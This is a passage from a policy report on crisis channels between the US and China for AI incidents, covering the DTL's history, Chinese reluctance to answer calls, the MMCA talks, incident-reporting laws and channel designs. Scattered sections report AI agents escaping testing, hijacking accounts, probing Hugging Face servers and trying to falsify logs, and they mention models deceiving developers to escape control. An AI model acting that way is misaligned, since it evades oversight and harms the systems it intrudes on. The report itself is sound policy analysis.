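In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship's crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages and then ignored them. Neither Pacific Forum nor Freeman and McFarland found any sign that either government used the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), so the case is not evidence that a Chinese minister refused a call.

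The one clear success came in autumn 2020, when some people in Beijing feared that President Trump would start a fight to help his re-election. The South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* mentions unfounded rumours of an American attack on islands that China claims. Participants in unofficial talks passed the worry on to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, then used the DTL to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. He offered only a denial, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it changed minds there. But China took the call and seems to have welcomed it.

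In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach his Chinese counterpart. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended the hotline. Elmgren and Koh say that Beijing never formally did so, but cancelled so many related military talks that the DTL became unusable in practice.

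The clearest refusal came in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked for a call on the DTL, but the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined. His ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The Independent reported that a Pentagon official, Ely Ratner, then told senators that efforts to open more lines with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had also failed so far because "the PLA is not answering that call".

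Even a willing minister might find the DTL too slow. Elmgren and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice, so a call arranged by the rules could come later than the delayed contacts of 2001 and 2009. The two governments can presumably agree to skip the notice, but either can insist on it if it would rather wait.

China is known to have taken a crisis call on the DTL in only one of the five episodes since the line opened. The channel in the earlier invented example was worth $25 million a year if it reliably carried messages, but it would be worth only $5 million if it worked in one crisis out of five. Five cases are very few, though, and in 2016 there may have been no call to answer. The list probably also leaves out successes, because a refused call makes the news while a call that calms people down may stay secret. Nearly all these accounts come from Americans, and Chinese officials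 might describe some of the calls differently.

### Why Beijing holds back

Freeman and McFarland, who both worked on China at the US Institute of Peace, offer several explanations. One, which their title calls "seatbelts for speeders", is that Chinese leaders think a crisis line encourages the United States to take risks. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when protected from some of the consequences. China wants American surveillance ships and planes to stay farther from its coast. If a phone call can calm tensions after any collision, the Americans have less reason to leave.

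Chinese officers have said much the same to American ones. According to Kan, at a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010 they rejected the idea that a collision could be an accident. They argued that American operations near China created the risk, so another crash would be the Americans' fault alone. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) quotes the Chinese military's statement after talks in May. The statement praised communication between the two forces but still condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China".

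Freeman and McFarland also argue that Beijing sees a crisis as an opportunity. Chinese strategists write about using crises to show resolve and win concessions, sometimes through controlled escalation. An American president who can't get through has to worry about what China will do next, and a friendly early call would give up that advantage. In 2001, Jiang held the American crew while he pressed for an apology and compensation.

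China's relative weakness may make it more secretive. Hu Bo of Peking University contends that the Soviet Union could risk being open with the United States because the two were militarily balanced, while China is not in that position. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction". Weakness better explains why China would withhold facts about its forces than why it wouldn't pick up a phone. China was also much stronger in 2023 than in 1999, and it still refused to talk.

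The remaining explanation is that Chinese officials wait for permission to speak. Information flows down the Chinese system more easily than up, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks an accusation of disloyalty. So everyone waits for the top leaders to agree on a position, which can take days. After China tested an anti-satellite weapon in January 2007, its foreign ministry said nothing publicly about it for 12 days. Kan adds that China's defence minister commands no forces and mainly handles foreign contacts. The American defence secretary can give orders to commanders, but the Chinese minister on the DTL would have to ask somebody else to do so.

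The timing of the replies helps distinguish these explanations. Delays of 12 to 24 hours, as in 2001 and 2009, are roughly what we would expect if officials were waiting for instructions. Waiting can't explain the refusal in 2023, because the ministry published its reason for not talking and so already had its instructions. The several days of silence in 1999 could fit either explanation.

A better procedure could shorten the wait for instructions. Freeman and McFarland like Ruhl's idea of a text line on which a junior official could confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. But no procedure would help much if Chinese leaders had decided that silence served them better.

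China's need for information also seems to have mattered. In 2020 it feared an attack and had a question that only Washington could answer. In 1999 and 2023 the Americans wanted to discuss something they had already done, and Beijing was more interested in showing its anger. Freeman and McFarland draw a similar contrast between 2020 and 2023, and suggest that the two governments disagree about what counts as a crisis. This explanation is plausible, but one success is too little evidence to establish it.

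China has been much keener to negotiate channels than to use them. It began talks on the leaders' line after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. In 2014 it signed two agreements on military notifications and safe behaviour, months after pulling out of a joint cybersecurity group over American charges against Chinese military hackers. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China values such negotiations as a way to repair relations. If they are right, China's agreement to build a channel for AI incidents is little evidence that anyone will answer it.

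The United States has also cut off contact. It suspended military ties after the Tiananmen killings in 1989. After the 2001 collision, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted those ties, approving visits case by case. In 1950, Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War but never asked Beijing whether the warnings were serious.

### The maritime talks that keep resuming

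Godek and Elmgren base their proposal for an AI dialogue on the MMCA. They think it shows that the two governments can keep talks going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and each side gets some practical or strategic benefit. The MMCA has lasted almost 29 years, with several interruptions.

| Period | What happened to the meetings | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 to March 2000 | None on record | Protest over the Belgrade bombing |
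| 2007 | None | Growing doubts about what the talks were for |
| 2011 | A working group met, but there was no annual meeting | Unclear |
| December 2020 | Chinese officers did not join a planned online session | A dispute over the agenda |
| August 2022 to April 2024 | Suspended | Protest over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |

The three long gaps add up to about three and a half years, or roughly an eighth of the agreement's life. That is a fairly good record for a dialogue between rivals. It is a much weaker record for a crisis channel, which has to be open during a crisis, because two of the gaps began with one. The talks stopped when Pelosi landed in Taiwan and had not resumed when the balloon appeared six months later.

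The MMCA was not meant for use during a crisis. Kan describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking", with no emergency procedure and no rules for how crews should behave. The two militaries took eight years to hold their first joint exercise under it, a search and rescue drill in 2006. For much of that time they argued about whether American ships could operate within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. Randy Schriver, a former US diplomat, said in 2009 that China cared more about stopping American surveillance than about the agreement.

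The talks became more concrete after 2014, when the two militaries agreed on rules for encounters at sea. They added an annex on encounters in the air the next year. Officers can now compare what their crews did with a shared text. It is hard to tell whether this has made encounters safer. The Washington Times (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, while the talks were suspended, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of many risky manoeuvres. The Pentagon had made similar complaints in 2010 and 2014, when the talks were running.

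An AI dialogue modelled on the MMCA could therefore be useful for agreeing on definitions and reviewing old incidents, but still stop during the next confrontation over Taiwan. Elmgren and Koh hope to reduce that risk by having civilian agencies run their channel, since political disputes seem to disrupt military contacts most easily. The evidence for this is mixed because, as Kimmel points out, China also ended talks on law enforcement and climate change in protest at Pelosi's visit.

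At least one channel between the two countries was more reliable. In the 1950s, when the two governments did not recognise each other and President Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons, their officials began regular talks that lasted until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Freeman and McFarland say the meetings may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but are credited with reducing the risk of war at several points. Because the talks were low-profile, suspending them would have been a weak public protest. Freeman and McFarland want Washington to look for similarly low-profile channels, including unofficial ones, that Beijing is less likely to cut off.

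### The military talks of November 2026

Military contacts are now better than they have been for years. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 as the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. UA.News called this the group's first meeting, but China's defence ministry called it the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The Chinese count is more plausible because the group, then called the Crisis Communications Working Group, first met by video in October 2020, according to a Pentagon statement carried by Defense-Aerospace. Four meetings in six years is still few for a group that is supposed to prepare for emergencies.

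The Pentagon said the officials had discussed additional channels for exchanging information quickly, but gave no details. The officials were also fairly junior, with the United States sending the head of the Pentagon's China office and China sending a senior colonel. Analysts cited in World Journal's *美中磋商軍事備忘錄 討論台海、核武應對 卻因這原因進展緩慢* doubt that the group could handle anything bigger than a close encounter between ships or aircraft.

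The MMCA meeting in Shanghai, the sixth since the talks resumed, followed from 18 to 20 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* quotes the American command on "discussions between operators" about unsafe encounters, while the Chinese navy said the aim was to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week. If Chinese officers meet the Americans because the leaders are on good terms, the meetings may stop when the leaders fall out.

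The two governments have not finished a planned memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Beijing announced it on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026), citing Chinese state television, reported that the two sides would sign it as soon as possible. The White House left it off its list of results from the visit. According to UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, Beijing didn't say in its announcement whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define which events require a call.

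This time the delay seems to come from Washington. World Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing wants to finish the memorandum, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about its scope, including whether it should cover major crises such as one over Taiwan. In early December, The Korea Times still described progress as slow. China tends to negotiate channels when relations are improving, so its eagerness now doesn't show that its habit of closing them has changed.

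### Would China treat an AI incident differently?

China's leaders take AI emergencies seriously. Elmgren and Koh report that the National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi recently called "technological loss of control" a concern. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). CISS, the Tsinghua centre, also argues for international cooperation when AI systems fail unexpectedly.

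But a plan for domestic emergencies doesn't commit China to telling other governments about them. The plan also lists epidemics, and the Wuhan outbreak showed how slowly news of one can reach other governments. The plan does give officials a reason to detect AI incidents and report them to their superiors, which has to happen before Beijing can tell Washington.

Some of the motives for silence are also weaker when the incident involves software. China could answer a call about an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California without legitimising anything it objects to, such as American patrols near its coast. The agent may still be running inside Chinese networks, in which case Chinese officials would need facts from the Americans, as they did in 2020.

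Chinese officials would still need permission to answer, and AI could make it harder to get. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists four Chinese bodies that played supporting roles in an earlier round of AI talks, including the internet regulator and the ministries for science and industry. Each may want a say before anyone answers an awkward question from Washington.

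China's preference for working through the United Nations is a smaller obstacle than it looks. In September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the new AI arrangements with Washington meant that China was changing its position on global governance. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel, but said China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through the AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

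China's habit of suspending talks in protest is more worrying. Geopolitechs writes that Beijing has treated the AI dialogue partly as a pillar of the wider relationship, somewhat like the earlier climate talks, while Washington has treated it as a specialised way to manage risk. If Beijing values the dialogue as a sign of good relations, it can signal bad ones by stopping it. China suspended the climate talks within days of Pelosi's visit, even though they dealt with a shared danger and had no military content.

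So when tensions were low, China would probably answer a call about a runaway AI system that threatened both countries. It would be less likely to answer a call about an American drone that had fired on a Chinese ship, because every motive for silence would apply. It would be even less likely to answer if the two countries were already in a confrontation over Taiwan.

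## Could a government know enough to warn in time?

A well-prepared government could probably explain an AI incident to a rival within a day, but explanations took far longer in the two best-documented cases of 2026. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in ten days after it began, and the Australian prime minister's office heard about the break-in at the health portal after about three months. Most of the delay came before any official had information to pass on, so a faster channel between governments would hardly have shortened it.

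### From the laboratory to the other capital

Suppose an AI agent being tested in California gets onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network. The news has to pass through five steps before the US government can explain the incident to the Chinese government. The times below are rough guesses. The slower ones are based, where possible, on the events of 2026 or on the law, and the faster ones assume that the people involved have practised.

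| Step | Well prepared | Unprepared | Basis for the slower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company notices that its agent is responsible | 1 hour | 7 days | OpenAI took about a week in July |
| It decides that the incident is serious | 4 hours | 2 days | A guess |
| It tells its government | 1 hour | 15 days | California's normal deadline |
| Officials assess the report | 6 hours | 5 days | Australian officials took five days to confirm the weakness in the portal |
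| Someone approves a message to the other country | 3 hours | 4 days | The news took four more days to reach the Australian prime minister's office |
| Total | 15 hours | 33 days | |

The second step may take longer than two days, because companies can see odd behaviour without recognising that it matters. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May a team at OpenAI had noticed models reaching the open internet during testing. The Hugging Face break-in began 46 days later. OpenAI has since conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

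The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. According to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, OpenAI and Hugging Face first discussed the intrusion around 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI says the article contains inaccuracies but hasn't said what they are. Both companies were in the United States and had no diplomatic reason to avoid each other.

Chinese leaders would probably take days to respond to an agent that was only reading the electricity company's files, but perhaps only hours if it had reached the controls of the grid. A message after 15 hours would be early enough in the first case but might be too late in the second, and a message after 33 days would be useless in both.

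A prepared channel speeds up only the last step, from four days to three hours in these estimates. How much that helps depends on the other four steps.

| Time until Beijing hears | Improvised message | Prepared channel |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reporting at home | 33 days | 29 days |
| Fast reporting at home | 4½ days | 15 hours |

If Chinese leaders decided after three days, the message would reach them in time only with both fast reporting and a prepared channel. If reporting were slow, the channel wouldn't raise the chance of a timely message, so *a* in the earlier formula, which measures that increase, would be zero.

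Beijing could partly solve this problem by asking American officials. The Chinese company might find the intruder before the Californians noticed it was missing. If Beijing then asked about it, American officials could ring the few companies that build such agents and have them search their records. That could make most of the first three steps unnecessary. But the FBI heard about the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible, so officials would need to know in advance whom to ring.

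### What the law requires

Legislators wrote the main reporting laws to protect the public and had no reason to consider what diplomats might need. Most reports under these laws go to regulators.

| Rules | Deadline | Do they cover incidents inside a laboratory? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes, if the incident meets a narrow definition | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases |
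| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes, with the same definition | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| EU code for the most capable general-purpose models, voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, throughout a model's life | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
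| EU rules for high-risk AI systems, mostly postponed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, they concern systems on the market | National authorities |
| China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025 | 1 to 4 hours, then up to an hour more to reach national level | Only if the incident harms networks or data | Sector supervisors and police for critical infrastructure; internet regulators for most others |

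California's definition could exclude the incidents that worry advocates of a channel. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident." Two involve death or injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model and the other after its developer loses control of it. A third is harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

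An agent that broke into a Chinese ministry and hurt nobody could meet only the fourth. The Hugging Face agents might have met it, since VOA reports that they tried to falsify logs, but a company could argue that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that trained a dangerous model with fewer wouldn't have to report anything.

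New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law applies in full only to developers of the largest models. Some of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million, and the fines are small for companies of that size.

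The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to be reported "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category fits an escaped agent better than anything in the American laws, but the report goes to Brussels, which is not part of the planned US-China channel.

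The EU's rules for high-risk systems matter less for now. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) said that providers would have to report serious incidents from August 2026, and Jones Walker (2025) gives the deadlines as two to 15 days. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed most duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed sections, which include the one that defines a high-risk system but not the article on incident reports. The reporting duty may therefore already be in force but cover hardly any systems.

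None of these Western deadlines would have produced an earlier explanation in July. They run from when a company discovers an incident or its own part in one, and OpenAI's delay came before that. If OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own, it would have had until 23 July under New York's law, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August under California's law, but it went public on 21 July.

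China's deadlines are much shorter. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to tell their supervising department and the police. In a serious case, the department has another half an hour to tell the regulator and the national police. Most other companies have four hours to tell provincial officials, who have one more hour to pass on a serious case. According to *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (Huld, 2025), a company must report if, for example, the main functions of critical infrastructure stop for more than 30 minutes or the loss exceeds 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An incident in which an AI agent quietly copied unimportant files might not have to be reported.

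These rules deal mainly with incidents in a company's own network. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into an American bank and did no damage in China, it isn't clear that the laboratory would have to report the break-in. China also has a rule specific to generative AI, but Wei and Heim describe it as a duty to report illegal content, which doesn't fit an escaped agent either.

So if the Californian agent disrupted the Chinese electricity company, the Chinese government could know within about 90 minutes of the company finding out. The US federal government might not know for weeks, and then only if California chose to pass the report on. California's law allows the state to share reports with the federal government but doesn't require it, and officials must first strongly consider trade secrets and national security. New York's office can also choose whether to share reports. Of these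 rules, only China's routinely require companies to alert any kind of national security body, in this case the police. For about the first two weeks, China could be the only government that knew about the disruption, and it would have reason to suspect an attack.

### Why the facts come slowly

An agent using a stolen account looks like the account's owner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September 2026 an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two accounts four months earlier. The agents had used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. OpenAI said it had already disclosed what happened that day, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what its August report described.

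That investigation concerned one website. If an agent used accounts and rented servers in five countries, investigators would need records from companies in all five, and some of those companies would want a court order first.

Besides the falsified logs, there may be gaps in the records. A source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some of OpenAI's earlier tests. The European Commission wants companies to keep records continuously because, as act legal explains, the relevant information is often scattered, short-lived and easy to overwrite by the time anyone knows it matters.

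When the developer and the user of an AI model are different companies, each has part of the evidence. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, notes that developers know how a model behaves while the companies using it see what it does in practice. Their contracts often stop them from seeing each other's data. Investigators frequently can't tell which system was involved or how it had been modified.

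Even with good records, the developer may not know why its system acted as it did. OpenAI published its fullest account more than a month after announcing the break-in. Reporting rules already allow for such delays. Under the EU code, a company gives the chain of events in its first report and can leave the analysis of the cause until as late as 60 days after it has resolved the incident. In China, a company that can't yet establish the cause can start by reporting only what happened and how it has responded.

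Governments could warn each other in the same order, describing what the agent did before anyone can explain it. A rival government would most want to know whether somebody had ordered the intrusion. The developer can help answer that fairly early, because it can look up the task it set once it knows the agent is its own.

Companies also have reasons to delay reporting. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of fines discourages people from reporting. China treats companies more leniently if they took reasonable precautions and report on time. An American developer might also worry that Washington would pass its technical details to Beijing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that whether the channel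 lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

### Do machines act too fast for diplomacy?

An automated weapon can fire in less than a second, and an AI agent can do most of its damage overnight. The Future Society suggests that waiting to respond until a serious incident is detected may be too slow, however quickly people detect it.

A telephone call cannot stop an exchange that lasts seconds. But such an exchange becomes a war only if leaders decide to retaliate further, and they usually take hours or days to decide. In the wargame with the misfiring destroyer, for example, a message that arrived the next morning could still have affected how Chinese leaders responded.

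This answer works for most stray drones and most intrusions, but there are at least three kinds of incident for which it fails:

- False missile warnings. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. If an AI system wrongly reports a launch, leaders may have to decide before anyone has checked the system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Even the well-prepared chain above would take 15 hours, so it would have to skip almost every step.
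- Automatic retaliation. If both sides let machines return fire, the retaliation that a message was meant to prevent may be over before anyone sends it. The message could then help only to prevent the next round, and by that time both countries would have casualties to avenge.
- Fast-spreading systems. When a runaway agent threatens both countries, the purpose of a warning is to limit the damage. Leaders' slowness to retaliate is no help there, and a warning after 15 hours may reach networks that the agent has already entered.

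Against false missile warnings and automatic retaliation, governments can gain more by keeping people in charge of the decision to fire than by improving a crisis channel. Against a fast-spreading AI agent, they would do better to have companies and network defenders in the two countries exchange technical warnings directly, without waiting for diplomats to approve each one.

### Must domestic reporting come first?

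Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects one trigger for notification to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. California doesn't clearly require companies to report such an event, so the US government could promise to give notice of incidents it might not hear about.

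Elmgren and Koh would start on domestic reporting and crisis channels at the same time. They accept that poor visibility at home could lead to confusion, but argue that waiting until domestic reporting is fully mature "may take too long".

The earlier estimates support Triolo's view that faster reporting matters more than a channel. Faster reporting alone cut the delay from 33 days to four and a half, while a channel alone cut it only to 29. But negotiators needn't wait for better reporting before they start on a channel. If, to use invented figures, better domestic reporting took two years to set up and a channel took one, building them in turn would take three years and building them together would take two. Negotiators would also find out what each side needs to know, which would help legislators decide what companies should report.

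The best argument for Triolo's order is that a channel opened too early could mislead. In the earlier example, China's suspicion of an attack rose from 40% to 73% when it expected a denial and heard nothing. A government that opens a channel before it can learn about its own companies' incidents will often be silent because it doesn't know about them. The two governments could reduce this danger by using the channel mainly for questions at first, and by telling each other which incidents their companies must report. Washington could also keep a list of night contacts at the companies that build the most capable agents, so that it can find out whose agent is responsible when Beijing asks about an intruder.

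## What does a working channel need, and what have the US and China built?

A working channel needs people on duty at both ends, an agreement about which events call for a message, and a procedure that both sides have practised. The United States and China have publicly agreed to set one up and have named the two officials who lead the wider AI talks, but they have published almost nothing else about it.

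### What happens between an incident and a message

Suppose American officials learn that a Californian company's AI agent is inside a Chinese electricity company's network. They first have to decide whether to tell Beijing. They can decide more quickly if the two governments have already agreed on a trigger, which is a description of the events each expects to be told about. An agreed trigger also gives officials less room to keep an embarrassing event quiet.

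Specialists differ on which incidents would trigger the channel. Triolo expects them to include unauthorised access by an AI agent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed notice of incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing Deutsche Welle. The table applies these three triggers to invented events, and its answers are judgements.

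| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious physical or economic harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent reads statistics on a Chinese government website | Yes | No | Arguable |
| An American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| An American drone strays towards Chinese ships but hits nothing | No | No | Probably |
| A Chinese chatbot's medical advice slowly gets worse | No | No | No |

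The stray drone in Ruhl's argument for a channel falls outside the first two triggers. The American wording could cover it, but each government would have to guess what the other considers a threat.

The trigger also affects how a government interprets silence. In the earlier example, silence raised China's suspicion of an attack from 40% to 73% if it expected a denial, and only to about 41% if there was no channel. Suppose the trigger is so vague that China sees an even chance that Washington thinks it covers the event. Silence would then follow 45% of accidents and 62.5% of attacks, and China's suspicion would be:

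(0.4 × 0.625) ÷ (0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 × 0.45) = 0.25 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 48%

A vague trigger protects an innocent government that hasn't yet heard about the incident, but it also makes it safer for a guilty government to stay silent.

Once the Americans decide to send a message, someone in Beijing has to read it. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so office hours in the two capitals never overlap. OpenAI told the Australian government about the health portal by emailing a general inbox, and staff took about 36 hours to notice the message. In Syria in 2016, the Russian officer waited to speak to a particular American while the bombing continued. A desk staffed around the clock, with a deputy who can take over, would avoid both problems.

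The person on duty needs permission to confirm that a message has arrived and to ask technical questions without consulting anyone first. This matters especially in China, where officials tend to wait for the top leaders to agree on a position.

Some of the staff must also understand AI. A diplomat could correctly translate a warning that an agent has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) without realising that the copy may keep running after the developer shuts down the original. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

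With a message template, those people don't have to decide under pressure what to include. For the electricity company, the most useful entries would be when the intrusion began, which addresses the agent is using and how to stop it. Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing from the OECD's framework, the AI Incident Database and a CSET scheme for classifying AI harms. All three deal mainly with past events, so the governments would need to add entries about what the system is still doing.

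The Chinese officer must also be sure that the message comes from the American government. Criminals who had attacked the company with a stolen model might send a false explanation, and so might the runaway agent. In 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers. On the 1963 hotline, each government encoded its messages with tapes that it delivered through its embassy in the other capital, so an outsider couldn't easily forge a message. Governments can now use digital signatures, but they still have to exchange the keys beforehand. They should also keep the equipment off any network that an agent might break into.

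A receipt lets the sender tell a refusal to answer from a technical fault. If none comes within, say, 15 minutes, the Americans know to try the embassy. If one comes and nothing follows, they know Beijing has the message and is waiting. A person should send the receipt, because an automatic one shows only that the equipment is working.

Regular tests find many faults before a crisis. Operators on the Moscow-Washington hotline test it every hour. But such tests check only the equipment and the operators. Chinese officials answered test calls on the DTL but avoided using it for anything of substance. A harder test would be to send a report of an invented incident at an inconvenient hour and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act. Writing such tests would also produce some concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, which Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council,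 a Washington think tank, told VOA are still lacking.

After a real incident or a test, officials can compare the messages with what investigators later found. For example, if the American list of addresses was incomplete, they can find out whether the company didn't know about the missing addresses or someone in Washington removed them.

Most of this is easier in writing. Nobody can usefully read a thousand server addresses over the telephone. With a written message, translators can check their wording, engineers and diplomats can read it at the same time, and everyone has a record for the review. The telephone is better for quick questions, as when the Russian officer had to get an air strike stopped. A sensible arrangement would be to send the first message as text, then call once both sides know whom they are dealing with.

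### The IAPS design

IAPS developed the most detailed public proposal in two stages. In their preview, Elmgren and Koh recommended a channel between the United States and China alone, because those two lead in advanced AI and a small group would find it easier to agree. The channel would carry technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by criminals. It would be voluntary and would exclude attribution, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. Elmgren and Koh also want both governments to recognise the channel formally, with provisions for renewing it, and to keep it ready through routine exchanges.

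The channel would have three tiers, each with its own rules for when officials use it and how it works. Elmgren and Koh don't define the tiers in the preview, but they draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. So the tiers probably range from routine exchanges, to notice of a particular incident, to close contact while both governments respond to it.

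Elmgren and Koh describe one way civilian agencies could run the channel. On the American side, the State Department would lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that has agreements to test the major American companies' models before release. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI centre could similarly have a diplomat as director and a CAISI official as deputy.

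In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and is close to the top leaders. Elmgren and Koh hope that the Cyberspace Administration could pass a notice to technical staff "without first traveling up the political chain". If Chinese leaders allowed this, it would remove one of the most likely causes of delay. The agency is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and they want it to take part only in its state role.

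The standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren proposed in September would have four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
2. exchanging routine information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
3. establishing procedures for incident notification
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing how both sides handled it

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. The governments would introduce the structure in phases.

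Definitions are a sensible place to start, because officials can't apply a trigger if they disagree about what an incident is. CISS has suggested starting with the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks. The first two are close to Elmgren and Koh's list. Systemic risks mostly develop too slowly for an emergency notice and would suit the regular meetings better.

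The design is weakest in how it handles military AI in the physical world. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for it, including the MMCA and the DTL. A warning about a stray drone would go through the kind of channel that China has been quickest to close, while a warning about an escaped agent would go through a new civilian one. There is a good reason to use military channels for drones, because the officers who operate a drone know where it is going and a civilian desk would have to call them to find out. But this means using the least reliable channel for the incidents most likely to kill someone. The civilian desk could at least pass on military messages when the DTL goes unanswered.

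Elmgren and Koh also expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. They answer that neither government can bargain this way if both feel they need the channel equally. They see signs of this equal need in Xi's concern about loss of control and in the Trump administration's turn towards closer oversight after the limited release of Claude Mythos.

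### Other designs

The simplest alternative is a secure line on the Cold War model, which US Senator Maria Cantwell favours. Governments know how to build one, and it would solve the problems of authentication and delivery. They would still need to agree on what counts as an incident and have people who could understand the messages.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Triolo, who wants a crisis management mechanism with agreed red lines, or limits on what each side may do. The red lines would cover AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, stolen models and use by third parties. They would make good triggers for using the channel, because crossing one would obviously call for a message. But they would be very hard to negotiate. To agree on a red line for hacking, each government would have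 to say which of its own operations it would give up.

MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the talks can achieve for now. They propose that technical specialists from the two governments meet regularly and share how they test for and reduce a short list of risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and faulty code in critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt safety measures because it thought they were good ideas, without bargaining over them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel". The two sides might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

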